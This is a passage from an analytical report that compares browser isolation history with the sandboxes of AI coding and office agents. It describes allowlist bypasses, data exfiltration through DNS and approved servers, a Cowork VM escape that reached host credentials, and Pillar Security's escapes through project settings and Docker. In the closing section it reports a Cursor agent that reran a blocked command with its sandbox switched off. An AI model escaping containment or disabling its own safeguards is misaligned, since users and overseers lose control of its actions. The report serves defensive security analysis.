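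The other fault concerned where a host name ended. Suppose the allowlist permits any name that ends in google.com. The security researcher Aonan Guan found that a malformed name could pass this test because the filter read all of it, while the operating system stopped partway through and connected to a different host. As with browsers and plug-ins in 2007, the component that approved the destination and the component that made the connection interpreted the name differently.

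The filter could be bypassed this way for more than five months, starting with the product's general release in October 2025. Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90 in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it had found the flaw itself and shipped the fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March, three days before Guan's report.

Guan also objected to how Anthropic informed its users. Anthropic published the empty-allowlist flaw as a fault in the library, which many Claude Code users have never heard of. It gave the host-name flaw no public identifier and left it out of the release notes. This criticism seems fair even if Anthropic's dates are right, because a company that had relied on the block-all setting was not told to check what its agents had sent out during those five weeks.

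Vercel, a cloud hosting company, resolves the first ambiguity the other way. In its *Sandbox firewall*, an empty policy blocks all outside traffic, including DNS lookups. So does a policy that lists only forbidden addresses, though an administrator might expect it to allow everything else. The administrator will soon notice the mistake because installations and downloads fail. If a filter instead allows all traffic when the policy is empty, the agent's work succeeds and nobody has a reason to look for the error.

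### An approved server that makes its own requests

Vercel's product still had a different kind of fault, which let data out through an approved server. Vercel had told developers that a sandbox could reach only the domains they listed. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how the security start-up AIR demonstrated the fault in October 2026. Code in the sandbox sent an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file that a computer uses to prove its identity. While handling the certificate, the approved server made a request to a server that the attacker controlled, and that request carried the data.

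The sandbox communicated only with a host on its allowlist, so its filter enforced the rule as written. The leak occurred one step later, where the filter could not monitor it. The package service in OpenAI's July incident created a similar route.

AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that the fault would be very hard to patch and that Vercel did not yet know how to do it. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's questions, and no later reply or fix appears to be public. AIR has found no sign that anyone exploited the fault but can't rule it out. AIR sells AI security, and a single demonstration doesn't show how many approved servers would behave this way.

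Vercel knew about this general kind of failure. Two months earlier, Tuttle (2026) had warned on the company's site, in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, that a trusted package service could become a relay. Tuttle also warned about open DNS, empty allowlists that permit everything, and host names that two components interpret differently. These warnings closely match the faults in the table, which suggests that specialists understood the problem well by mid-2026. But a vendor that understands a class of fault may not recognise every server that can cause it.

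Vercel's documentation describes a related limit in its firewall. For an ordinary allowlist entry, the firewall checks only the unencrypted host name, and the encrypted request can name a different host. If both are on the same large hosting service, the request may reach a site the administrator never approved. Many hosting services reject such mismatches, but the firewall doesn't stop them by default.

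Vercel suggests listing hosts that serve a single purpose, or having the firewall decrypt the connection and correct the name. Decryption might also help against AIR's attack, because the firewall would open its own connection to the approved server and would not need to pass on a certificate that the sandboxed code offered while setting up the original connection. Whether this works depends on where in the exchange the certificate appears. Decryption would not stop an approved server from fetching an address contained in an ordinary request.

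### Closing every route by default

These cases support blocking every protocol by default and opening only those a task needs, because a list of forbidden protocols leaves open any its author forgot. Vercel's firewall runs outside the sandbox's virtual machine and intercepts both TCP connections and DNS lookups, so it works whether or not a program cooperates. Docker's *Default security posture* describes a similar arrangement, in which an internal resolver enforces the network policy and most other protocols are blocked by default.

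Where programs can use a proxy, the sandbox doesn't need a resolver of its own. The program gives the proxy a host name, and the proxy takes these steps:

1. It rejects the name if it is malformed.
2. It compares the name with the allowlist and refuses anything that is not there.
3. It looks up the address.
4. It refuses the connection if the address belongs to an internal network that the policy does not permit.
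5. It connects to that same address, without a further lookup.

The order matters because a proxy that looked up a name before checking it would send out the message it was supposed to block. The fourth step applies dnswall's defence to agents, whose sandboxes often run close to a company's internal servers. The last step prevents rebinding because the name's address cannot change between the check and the connection. Rejecting malformed names at the start would have stopped the trick that Guan found, and it is easy to do because legitimate host names follow simple rules.

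Some programs can't use a proxy, so they need a resolver that answers only for names on the allowlist. A wildcard in the list leaves a gap. If the list allows every name under example.com, code can still look up invented names there, and whoever runs the name server for that part of the domain will receive them. A wildcard is fairly safe when one trusted company controls the whole domain, but much less safe when a hosting company lets customers run their own name servers under it.

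Rules based on numeric addresses can reopen the DNS channel entirely. Vercel warns that a policy that permits address ranges but no domains leaves lookups unrestricted, even if the ranges cover only a private network. AWS had the same weakness, but Vercel documents it. The warning helps administrators who read it, but someone who permits only private addresses probably expects the sandbox to have no internet access. Blocking lookups in that case would be a better default, with a separate setting to allow them.

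A filter should also fail closed, which means refusing traffic whenever it has no applicable rule, can't interpret a request or can't reach the component that decides. This will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, but people can see the interruption and fix it in minutes, whereas the empty allowlist in Claude Code went uncorrected for five weeks. CSP had to leave pages unrestricted when a site sent no policy, because millions of existing sites would otherwise have stopped working, but new sandboxes have far less old software to accommodate.

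Vendors can catch many of these faults by testing the strictest setting before each release. They have to monitor the receiving server as well as the sandbox, because a test that relies on error messages inside the sandbox can pass even when traffic gets out. When BeyondTrust first tried to reach its own server from AWS's runtime, the command appeared to fail, but the server had already received the lookup.

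No filter can control what an approved server does with a request, so vendors should describe each mode by what its filter checks. Vercel Sandbox can accurately say that it "connects only to the hosts you list", but not that data cannot leave. If a mode blocks ordinary connections but allows lookups, the vendor should say so where the customer chooses the mode. If a restriction turns out not to have worked, the vendor's notice should name the product customers use and give the dates when the restriction wasn't working, so that customers can check their logs and replace any credentials the agent could read.

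## Site Isolation and the containers and virtual machines that hold agents

A network filter restrains only code that stays inside the sandbox. Code that escapes can open its own connections from the host computer and read any files it finds there. Browser makers faced the same danger with web pages. Chrome's designers drew a boundary around page code in 2008 and had to redraw it ten years later because it enclosed too much private data.

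### Chrome's division of 2008

Operating systems run programs in processes, each with its own memory that other processes normally can't read. Older browsers did nearly all their work in one process. An attacker who exploited a serious bug anywhere in such a browser, such as in the code that decodes images, could often do whatever the user could do on that computer.

*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser*, by Barth, Jackson and Reis, describes how Chrome split its work between two kinds of process. A privileged browser process keeps the cookies and passwords, uses the network, and reads and writes files. Restricted page processes, roughly one per tab, parse untrusted pages, decode their images and run their scripts, and must go through the browser process for nearly everything else. When a user picks a file to upload, the browser process lets the page process upload that file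 without a separate prompt. A hijacked page process can't upload files the user never picked.

The split was meant to stop attackers from installing malware, recording what the user types into other programs, and stealing files. To estimate its value, Barth and colleagues reviewed 129 vulnerabilities patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 let an attacker run any code, and Chrome's design would have contained 38 of them. Another 11 would have been in the browser process. Eight of those came from passing badly checked input to the operating system. More sandboxing would not have helped, because some part of a browser has to make requests to the operating system.

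The design did not try to protect websites from each other. A page can contain frames from other sites, so one page process could hold pages from several sites. That process alone enforced the same-origin policy, so an attacker who took it over could obtain every site's cookies and all the passwords stored in the browser. Barth and colleagues accepted this because stricter research designs had broken existing websites.

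A bug found before Chrome's first release shows the limits of the protection. The bug was in how page processes handled XML, a common data format, and it let a malicious page request data it should not have been able to read. The browser process blocked requests for files on the user's disk but allowed requests for other websites' data, because ordinary pages routinely load images and style sheets from other sites.

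### What Spectre changed

Until 2018, an attacker needed a browser bug to steal one site's data from a process it shared with another site. Spectre, a family of attacks on processors, made this possible without a browser bug.

A processor often predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work can leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor. A program can detect these traces by timing how long it takes to read different pieces of data. Even if the browser's own checks had no errors, a malicious script could use wrong predictions to make the processor access memory that the script had no permission to read, and then work out the contents from the timing.

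Browser makers first tried to make the timing harder by reducing the precision of the clocks available to scripts, in some cases to a thousandth of a second, and switching off a memory-sharing feature that scripts could use as a clock. These measures disrupted legitimate applications, including the design program AutoCAD, and were incomplete, because scripts can build clocks in many other ways or amplify the signal until a coarse clock is good enough. Changes to the JavaScript compiler slowed some work by up to 15% and could not cover every variant of the attack.

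*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes the approach that Google chose instead. Google assumed that a script may be able to read everything in its own process, so it moved other sites' data into separate processes. When Firefox began to adopt the design, Mozilla's Anny Gakhokidze said that separate processes were the only way to protect memory against attacks like Spectre (quoted in The Hacker News, 2021).

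### How Site Isolation works

Google began work on Site Isolation years before Spectre, as a defence against ordinary browser bugs. The browser process assigns each page process to one site and records the assignment. A page that contains frames from four other sites therefore needs five processes. Features that used to search or draw a whole page at once, such as find and printing, now have to collect partial results from several processes without revealing one site's content to another.

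A "site" here is broader than an origin. Chrome treats `https://bar.foo.example.com:8000` as part of `https://example.com`, and the two can share a process. Chrome groups them because of `document.domain`, an early feature that lets related hosts declare a common domain. Up to 13.4% of page loads used it, and those pages would have stopped working if Chrome had separated every origin.

Separate processes alone did not protect private data, because a page can load images and scripts from any site. A malicious page could request a bank statement as if it were an image. The statement would fail to display, but its text would already be in the attacker's process. Chrome therefore filters responses before they reach the page's process and blocks those in formats that usually carry private data. Many servers label their files wrongly, so the filter also checks the beginning of each response. It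 blocks less than 1% of responses, whereas relying on labels alone would have blocked 20%, including scripts that many sites need.

The browser process does not rely on a page process to identify which site it represents. If a process assigned to one site requests another site's cookies, the browser process denies the request and can shut that process down, since an uncompromised page process would never make such a request.

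### What it cost, and what it left open

The Site Isolation project took five years, and about 350 people added or changed some 450,000 lines of code. Google released it in stages, first for browser extensions, then for sites that companies chose to isolate, and in mid-2018 for desktop users generally.

Reis and colleagues measured the effect on Chrome users on Windows over two weeks in October 2018.

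| Measure | Effect of Site Isolation |
|---|---|
| Page processes open, median user | 4.4 rose to 6.2 |
| Total memory | 9–13% more |
| Time until a page first shows content | At most 2.25% longer |
| The same, after pressing back or forward (25th percentile) | 28.3% longer (177 to 227 milliseconds) |

Memory use grew much less than the number of processes, because each process had less to do. In a laboratory test, memory use rose by 89% when the researchers loaded a single page that needed ten processes, with nothing else open. The increase was smaller for real users because they had several tabs open, and frames from the same site could share a process across those tabs. The new design also allowed Google to restore the precise clocks and remove the changes that had slowed JavaScript.

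There are signs that Site Isolation worked. Chrome received two reports of ways around the same-origin policy in the six months after the launch, down from nine in the six months before, and Site Isolation mitigated both. These numbers are small. The better evidence is that the researchers examined 94 such bugs from 2014 to 2018 and found that the design itself defends against them, within its stated limits.

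Site Isolation has considerable limits. Hosts within one site can share a process, although Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation* says that Chrome can also restrict a process to a single origin. Other sites' images, videos and scripts still enter a page's process. Stopping attacks that cross from one process to another, or into the operating system, requires fixes from the makers of processors and operating systems. PortSwigger reported that Google later fixed Site Isolation bypasses in several browser features and extended the protection to Android.

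### Three boundaries for agents

Agent vendors use boundaries with the same purpose, but around whole programs instead of web pages. These boundaries differ mainly in how much of the computer's operating system the enclosed code shares. The core of an operating system is the kernel, which programs must go through to open a file, start another program or use the network.

The lightest boundary is a set of rules that the kernel enforces. Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux work this way. The agent's commands run directly on the user's computer, and the kernel blocks any request the rules forbid. This adds almost no delay, but the agent's code and the user's other programs share the same kernel.

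A container gives programs their own view of the file system, but they normally still use the host's kernel. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the programs and the host's kernel. The substitute is an ordinary program that handles most requests itself, so the enclosed code has much less contact with the host's kernel. A virtual machine goes further by imitating a whole computer with its own kernel. A program called a hypervisor keeps it separate from the host.

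| Boundary | Anthropic product | What the code shares with the host | What a break would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | Claude Code | The kernel, and every file the rules let it read | Everything the user's account can reach |
| gVisor container | claude.ai | The server's kernel, reached mostly through gVisor | Anthropic's servers, and possibly other customers' sessions |
| Virtual machine | Cowork, when run locally | The hypervisor, and any folders the host attaches | The user's computer |

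Code behind any of these boundaries still shares a physical processor with other programs, so each boundary also relies on hardware and system fixes against attacks like Spectre.

The table ranks the boundaries by how hard they are to break, but a user also needs to know what is already inside them. A virtual machine that holds the user's whole disk exposes more to the agent, even if the agent never breaks out, than a simple container that holds one spreadsheet.

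### Anthropic's container and its local sandbox

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, so the code can't open files on the user's computer. The container's file system lasts for one session, which is long enough to analyse an uploaded spreadsheet but makes it hard to maintain a large program.

The container mainly protects Anthropic and its other customers. Before launch, Anthropic focused its review on the newer parts it had built around gVisor, reasoning that gVisor had already withstood years of attack. Anthropic says this judgement proved correct, and that across its products the standard components were dependable while its own allowlist proxy failed.

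Claude Code needs the user's files and tools, so it runs on the user's machine, and its sandbox relies on operating-system rules. A program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply those rules to each command. This allows legitimate commands to run when they can't work inside the sandbox, but Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injection or a tired user's click can cause the program to run something without the sandbox. Either could let an attacker bypass the sandbox without exploiting a flaw in the kernel.

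Anthropic defends the lighter boundary partly on the grounds that most people who use it are developers, who can read a command and judge whether it is dangerous. It recommends that vendors match the strength of isolation to the user's ability to supervise. That is sensible advice for people who can't supervise at all, but a weaker argument for giving developers less protection. Developers may not read every command, and their machines tend to hold more valuable credentials than other people's.

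### Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork is for office workers. Anthropic did not expect them to judge commands, so it wanted a boundary that would always apply, with no exceptions for them to approve. The first version ran in a full virtual machine, using software that Apple and Microsoft supply with their operating systems.

The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, just as Site Isolation keeps other sites' cookies out of a page's process. The machine received only a token for that session, which had narrower permissions and could be revoked by Anthropic without logging the user out. The user's working files had to be inside the machine, which is why they could be stolen in the January leak.

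Users could attach a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. These choices limit damage while barely restricting useful work. An agent that summarises contracts doesn't need to change them, and one that sorts photographs doesn't need to delete any. Anthropic warns that a folder can contain a symbolic link, a pointer to a file somewhere else. The software has to follow the link before it checks the location, because otherwise a link inside an approved folder can lead out of it.

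At first the agent loop, the program that passes the model's chosen actions to its tools, also ran inside the virtual machine. Anthropic considered this an advantage over Claude Code, because no program outside it could grant an exception. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working. Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. The agent could then keep talking to the user after a crash and help find the cause.

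Anthropic says the move had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections of any code the agent runs. That is right about code, but the loop now runs on the user's computer, so the argument holds only if the loop has no other tools that act directly on that computer.

Anthropic moved local MCP servers, the programs that connect Claude to other software on the computer, out of the virtual machine. Inside it, they were hard to audit, broke when the virtual machine updated, and couldn't reach local databases. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs and lets administrators decide which ones to allow.

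Chrome made a similar exception in 2008. It ran plug-ins such as Flash outside the sandbox with the user's full privileges, because existing plug-ins and websites would otherwise have failed. Barth and colleagues acknowledged that attackers could use flaws in plug-ins to install malware. In 2019 Reis and colleagues listed Flash, Java applets and older plug-ins among the most exploitable targets in browsers, and all of them were disappearing from the web. MCP servers may prove safer, since many are small and a company can review them. But a virtual machine does not protect against a tool that runs outside it, so an administrator who approves such a tool should judge it as a program with full access to the computer.

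### Security software that can't look inside

Many companies install endpoint detection software on employees' computers to watch for suspicious programs and file changes. Anthropic found that the virtual machine that confined Claude in Cowork also prevented this software from inspecting what was inside. The whole virtual machine looked like a single program to the software.

Anthropic's remedy was to let administrators retrieve logs of the agent's activity afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Administrators can use the logs to see how a leak happened, but not to stop one in progress.

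Only part of this loss is unavoidable with a strong boundary. In Chrome, the browser process handles every request that leaves a page process, and it can record illegal requests in the system log for a company's investigators. A program outside a virtual machine could likewise record each file the machine opens on the host and each connection it attempts, without looking inside the machine. These records would miss a program that searches files already in the machine, but they would cover the most important event, which is data leaving it.

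### The July 2026 finding

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports a demonstration that researchers at Accomplish AI published on 23 July. They connected one folder to a new Cowork session on a Mac and sent a short message. The agent read and wrote files all over the Mac without an approval prompt. It could have reached SSH keys and cloud credentials. According to Techzine, the researchers estimated that about half a million Mac users had been potentially vulnerable.

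The host had given the virtual machine write access to the Mac's entire file system and relied on the virtual machine's own Linux kernel to restrict that access to the virtual machine's administrator account. A flaw in that kernel let the agent gain administrator powers, and with them access to the Mac's files.

The flaw was public and, according to TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*, was fixed in mid-June, so a virtual machine with an up-to-date kernel would have resisted this attack. Updating promptly is worthwhile, but the whole disk would still have been attached and exposed to the next flaw of the same kind.

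Anthropic had said that Cowork's virtual machine contained the user's chosen folder and a settings folder, and that nothing else on the host was visible. This was true, at most, of ordinary programs in the machine. Anthropic had also explained that only two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms would still work if the agent gained administrator powers inside the machine, and that it kept the other four minimal because it relied on the outer two. On the Mac, however, the limit on which files the agent could reach turned out to depend on the mechanisms inside the machine.

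The Next Web reports that Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative" and issued no direct fix, although the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. People who still ran it locally remained exposed unless they changed their configuration. Three weeks earlier, another company, Armadin, had described an escape on Windows, according to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026). Anthropic did not accept it as a vulnerability because the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer.

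That reason doesn't fit the Mac finding, where the agent escaped from an ordinary session. Anthropic built the virtual machine assuming that Claude would at some point behave badly, so a way for Claude to get out is a failure of the product's main protection. The researchers proposed attaching only the folders that the user connected, a direct fix that would have served local users better than a change of default. As a fallback, they suggested making the shared disk read-only, which would stop an agent from altering the Mac but still let it read the keys.

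### Why a stronger wall would not have helped

The Cowork fault closely resembles the gap in Chrome's 2008 design. Chrome put data from many sites in one page process and relied on the code in that process to keep it separate. Cowork gave one virtual machine access to the user's whole disk and relied on the kernel in that machine to hide most of it. In both cases the outer boundary worked as designed, and strengthening it would not have helped, because once the protection inside it failed, everything the process or virtual machine could reach was exposed.

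Reis and colleagues explain why the outer boundary can't make up for this. An operating system can keep two processes apart, but it has little information about which data within a process needs separating, so the application's designers have to match their own divisions to the ones the system enforces. A hypervisor likewise has no way to determine that a user meant to share a folder of invoices but not the keys stored elsewhere on the disk. The user had just picked the folder, so Cowork's designers could have used that choice to limit which files were attached to the virtual machine.

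By default, a sandbox should therefore attach only what the user has chosen for the task, and a program outside the boundary should enforce that choice. This is easier for agents than it was for Chrome. Google spent five years separating sites because billions of existing pages had been written to share a process. Cowork already asks its user to choose a folder, and that choice determines where the division goes.

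Local virtual machines have their own drawbacks. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) relays an explanation that Rieseberg, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, gave in October. Users disliked how the local virtual machine took up disk space, drained the battery and reduced speed, and their tasks stopped when they closed the laptop. In the newer version, each session gets its own sandbox in the cloud, and sessions do not share state. Rieseberg's reasons for the move are mostly about convenience, so the protection against the Mac escape may be partly a side effect.

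In July, TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that local sessions were still available. Anthropic has since started running all new sessions on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans in the cloud, though tasks that users began on their own computers before 6 October can finish locally. Anthropic says organisations that already run Cowork on their desktops can continue, so how those local machines attach the disk still matters.

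Anything that escaped a cloud sandbox would reach Anthropic's servers instead of the user's Mac. Anthropic has a strong interest in preventing that, and it can fix a flaw there without waiting for users to update. The drawback is that Cowork now saves sessions and files to the user's Claude account instead of keeping them only on the computer. For confidential documents, some companies may reasonably prefer a well-configured local machine.

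Cowork in the cloud sometimes still needs a file from the user's computer. The desktop app then fetches it, playing the same role as the browser process in Chrome. If the app checks every request against the folders the user chose, a hijacked cloud session can get nothing else from the computer. If the app accepts the session's claims about what the user approved without checking them, a rule inside the sandbox is again the only protection for the user's disk.

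## Local services and project files trusted outside the sandbox

An agent can affect the computer outside its sandbox while obeying the sandbox's rules. It can write a file that another program later runs, or ask a service already running on the machine to act for it. In both cases, the damage happens in a program that the rules don't cover. Browser makers have dealt with similar problems in extensions, which read untrusted pages, and in pages that contact devices in the user's home.

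### Browser extensions

A browser extension is an add-on, such as an ad blocker, with powers that no web page has. Depending on its permissions, it can change every page the user visits, read the browsing history and send requests to other sites. It also has to read the pages it works on, which gives a malicious page a chance to attack it.

Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, describe three protections that Chrome introduced in 2009:

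- Each extension has two parts. Content scripts work on pages and have almost no powers of their own. The core holds the extension's powers and does not work on pages directly.
- Content scripts and the page's own scripts use separate memory, so a page can't tamper with the extension's variables.
- The developer lists the permissions the extension needs. An attacker who takes over the extension gets only those.

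The researchers reviewed 100 extensions by hand, half of them the most popular and half chosen at random. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the extensions and built attacks to confirm their findings. In 27 extensions, an attacker could take over the core. The study excluded malicious extensions, so all of these vulnerabilities were unintentional.

Separate memory worked very well, and only three extensions had vulnerable content scripts. Splitting each extension into a content script and a core was less reliable. Carlini and colleagues supposed that an attacker had taken over a content script that was actually secure, and found that in 38% of cases the attacker could then use some of the core's powers. The developers had let the core carry out the content script's requests without checking them properly.

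Data from a page could also reach the core without going through a content script. One extension kept a list of recently closed pages and copied their titles into its own page. Code in a title would have run there with all the extension's permissions. Five vulnerabilities came from titles and similar details, which the core received directly from the browser.

Without permissions, an attacker who took over any of the 27 vulnerable cores would have had every power the browser gives extensions. Permissions limited the damage, so that fewer than half of those extensions would have given the attacker access to all websites.

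Carlini and colleagues also found that 31 extensions had a flaw their developers could have avoided by following two simple practices, so the researchers argued for compulsory rules. Banning inline scripts and scripts loaded over unencrypted connections would have prevented 47 of the 50 flaws in extension cores. The ban on inline scripts alone would have broken 79% of the extensions, but developers could have adapted all of them without major changes. Chrome later made a Content Security Policy compulsory for extensions that used its new features, partly because of this study.

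AI products have since given extensions a way to reach beyond the browser. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that one extension could hijack AI features in five products, and that some demonstrations could access files and sensors. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman describes a flaw in Dispatch, a feature that sends work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop. Claude Desktop is a program outside the browser that runs commands on the user's computer. Because it trusted claude.ai, any extension with permission to control that website could use Dispatch to run code on the user's computer, or on another one signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch.

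### Web pages and the home network

Many routers, printers and desktop programs accept requests from anyone who can reach them. Their makers assumed that only people on the same network, or at the same computer, could reach them. But a web page's scripts run on the user's computer, so a public site can send requests from inside the home network. It might forge a request that changes a router's settings, even if the same-origin policy stops it from reading the reply.

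Google first planned to have local devices declare that they accepted such requests, which older devices could not do without new software. It then chose a permission that the user grants instead, called Local Network Access. Chrome holds a public site's request to the user's local network or own machine until the user allows that site to make it, and only sites with an encrypted connection may ask for permission (Chrome for Developers, 2025).

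Chrome offered the permission for testing in version 138 and made it the default in version 142, which Beyond Identity, a maker of sign-in software, dates to 28 October 2025. The first version did not cover WebSockets, which are connections that stay open so both sides can send data, or two other kinds of connection. After several delays, Chrome's developers approved extending the permission to WebSockets in March 2026, aiming for version 147. In that discussion, recorded in *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), one developer said that roughly 0.1% of page loads used WebSockets to contact local addresses. Some of that use came from sites checking for fraud.

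In *Intent to Ship*, Chao (2026) split the permission into one for the local network and one for the user's own machine. According to Chrome Platform Status, Chrome 154 closed another gap by applying the check to Background Fetch, a feature for long downloads.

The permission interrupts some legitimate work. Box, a file storage company, warns that its button for opening a file in a desktop program stops working if the user denies the permission. In mapping software, VertiGIS's *Local Network Access changes in Chromium* lists missing map layers and broken printing as possible effects. Companies can avoid these problems by approving particular sites in advance.

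This history supports requiring permission to access local addresses and checking every protocol that can reach them. A coding agent needs this check even more than a web page does, because its commands can use any protocol.

### Pillar Security's seven findings

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) describes seven ways out of coding agents' sandboxes. The three researchers, who work for Pillar Security, tested OpenAI's Codex, the code editor Cursor, and Google's Antigravity and Gemini CLI. In almost every case, the agent wrote something its sandbox allowed, and a trusted program outside the sandbox then ran it or relied on it. The findings fall into four classes.

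| Class | Product | What let the agent out | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox's rules did not mention | Google downgraded the report |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | A copy of Python in the project folder | Cursor fixed it |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | Git settings stored under an unexpected name | Cursor fixed it |
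| Project settings that act as code | Cursor | A hook, which is a command that runs at set moments | Cursor fixed it |
| Project settings that act as code | Antigravity | A task file that the editor later ran | Google downgraded the report |
| Commands judged by name | Codex | A Git command on the list of safe commands | OpenAI fixed it and paid a bounty |
| Privileged local service | Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI | Docker, a program that runs containers | Cursor fixed it, OpenAI called it informational, and the Gemini CLI team said its documentation covers the risk |

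Antigravity's sandbox on macOS allowed everything that its rules didn't forbid. This blocklist had the same weakness as a list of forbidden network protocols, and Pillar found operating-system features that Google had forgotten to block. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2*, notes that the other three products denied everything by default, which prevented the escape that had worked on Antigravity.

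The settings flaws are harder to fix because the programs involved were working normally. An editor constantly starts programs for the developer. Cursor's Python extension finds and runs a project's own copy of Python. Git can start a helper program named in its settings. If an agent can change that copy of Python or those settings, it can choose what runs outside its sandbox. Cursor's rules protected Git's settings by their location, but Git lets a project keep them in a folder with a different name, which the rules didn't cover.

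Codex had a list of commands that the agent could run without asking the user. One was a Git command that normally just displays information, but with certain options it has side effects that the list did not account for. Docker, which sells its own sandbox, describes another flaw, disclosed by Pillar in January, in how Cursor handled approved commands. A command's name is not enough to predict what it will do, because its options, the current folder and the project's settings can all change its behavior, and checking all of these reliably is difficult. It is safer to use the list only to decide when to ask the user, and to run every command inside the sandbox. Then, if the list is wrong, a command can run without the user's approval but gets no extra access.

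### Docker as a way out

Docker runs a background service with full control of its host, and any program that can send requests to that service can have it attach the host's folders to a container. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) notes that Docker's documentation says to let only trusted users control the service. Blocking an agent from opening the user's home folder doesn't protect that folder if the agent can ask Docker to open it. In Lisichkin's tests, the agent got read and write access to the whole home folder, including its SSH keys.

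The attack required Docker to be running and, in both Cursor and Codex, the user to have switched on the sandbox's network access. Cursor still rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behavior was unintended and paid for the report, but did not request an entry in the public database of flaws. It argued that its permission system blocks connections to local services like Docker unless the user's settings explicitly allow them. Lisichkin had reached Docker by switching on network access, so the two accounts seem inconsistent, though they may describe different versions of Codex.

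OpenAI's rule is right if it works as described. A developer who turns on network access to download packages has not agreed to give the agent control of the computer. On macOS, connecting to Docker's service counts as a network operation, so a simple network switch can easily allow both package downloads and Docker connections.

### Was Google right to call its cases hard to exploit?

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would need to trick the developer or get them to trust a repository containing a hidden instruction. The Next Web reports that Google did not patch either flaw.

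Google has a point that these attacks are unlikely to succeed, since the developer has to open the attacker's project and the model has to follow the injected instruction, which recent models usually refuse to do. But programmers routinely open strangers' projects, and the sandbox is there for the times when the model does follow an injection. One of the reports was also about Antigravity's Secure Mode, and someone who uses a mode with that name probably expects it to protect them from a hostile project.

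Pillar has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a product that monitors what happens when programs outside a sandbox pick up an agent's files, and its report says existing tools don't detect this activity. It also chose which products to test and does not say how many attempts failed, so its seven findings don't show how common such flaws are. There is good evidence that the flaws are real, since Cursor and OpenAI fixed several of them and Google called the reports valid. Another researcher, Ari Marzouk, had earlier found more than thirty flaws in AI coding tools, and Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* reports that every tool Marzouk tested was vulnerable.

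### Settings read before the user agrees

Many coding tools ask whether the user trusts a folder before working in it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before the user had answered. In the simplest, a developer downloaded a repository to review a proposed change, and its settings file contained a hook written by the attacker. Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, so the attacker's command ran before the question appeared.

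This was an ordinary software bug in which two steps ran in the wrong order. It didn't depend on a prompt injection, and no agent had written the file. Anthropic fixed all three cases by having the software read or run a project's settings only after the user accepts. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Codex had a similar fault, running commands from a project's configuration at startup without asking permission.

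The fix barely affects users, because the tool does the same work a moment later. How well it works depends on users considering their answer, and people who want to use a project have a strong reason to say yes. A safer default would let users open and read a project without running any of its settings, and ask only when a particular hook or program needs to run. Anthropic also advises developers to treat connections from the user's own machine like requests from the internet.

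### Browsers embedded in coding tools

Several coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview a web app or read documentation. On 29 October 2026, the company Forever Security published flaws in the browsers of five of them. Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that ordinary browsers follow three rules: a page cannot run commands on the computer, a local file cannot read the user's other files, and only the browser controls the address bar. Each of the five tools broke one of these rules.

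| Product | Consequence | State at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | A web page could get the agent to run a command after one key press | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | A page could display a false address | Fixed on 13 October |
| Codex | A local page could read any of the user's files and send them out | Not fixed |
| VS Code | The same | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | The same | Unclear |

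The file leak began with a web page stored inside a project. The agent offered the developer a link to the page, and one click was enough to leak files. Claude Desktop and Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, tried to limit such a page to the project folder, but they checked only the page itself and not a background script that the page could start. Codex had no such limit. Forever Security collected SSH keys and access tokens this way on its own test machine.

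Microsoft rejected the report because its editor asks users whether they trust a project. Anthropic also declined it at first, but accepted a matching report from another company a day later. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* that OpenAI told The Register it knew about the problem and was working on a solution. Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents, so, like Pillar, it benefits from publicity about such flaws.

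A developer who agrees to let an editor run a project's code may still expect a report page to behave as it would in Chrome, where a local page has much less access. Microsoft's answer would be reasonable if trusting a project meant accepting everything its pages might do. Forever Security's Gal Weizman told Zorz that everyone clicks "Trust" anyway, because the tools are useless otherwise.

Vendors could fix the file leak without interfering with previews by limiting each preview to the project's own files and any server the project runs. A preview almost never needs the user's SSH keys. The limit has to apply to every script the page starts.

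In the Cursor case, the sandbox at first blocked the attacker's command. The agent then reran the command with the sandbox off, although the page contained no instruction to do so. Whether the attack succeeded depended on the model. By default, an agent should not be able to switch off its own sandbox.

### What permission to write a file includes

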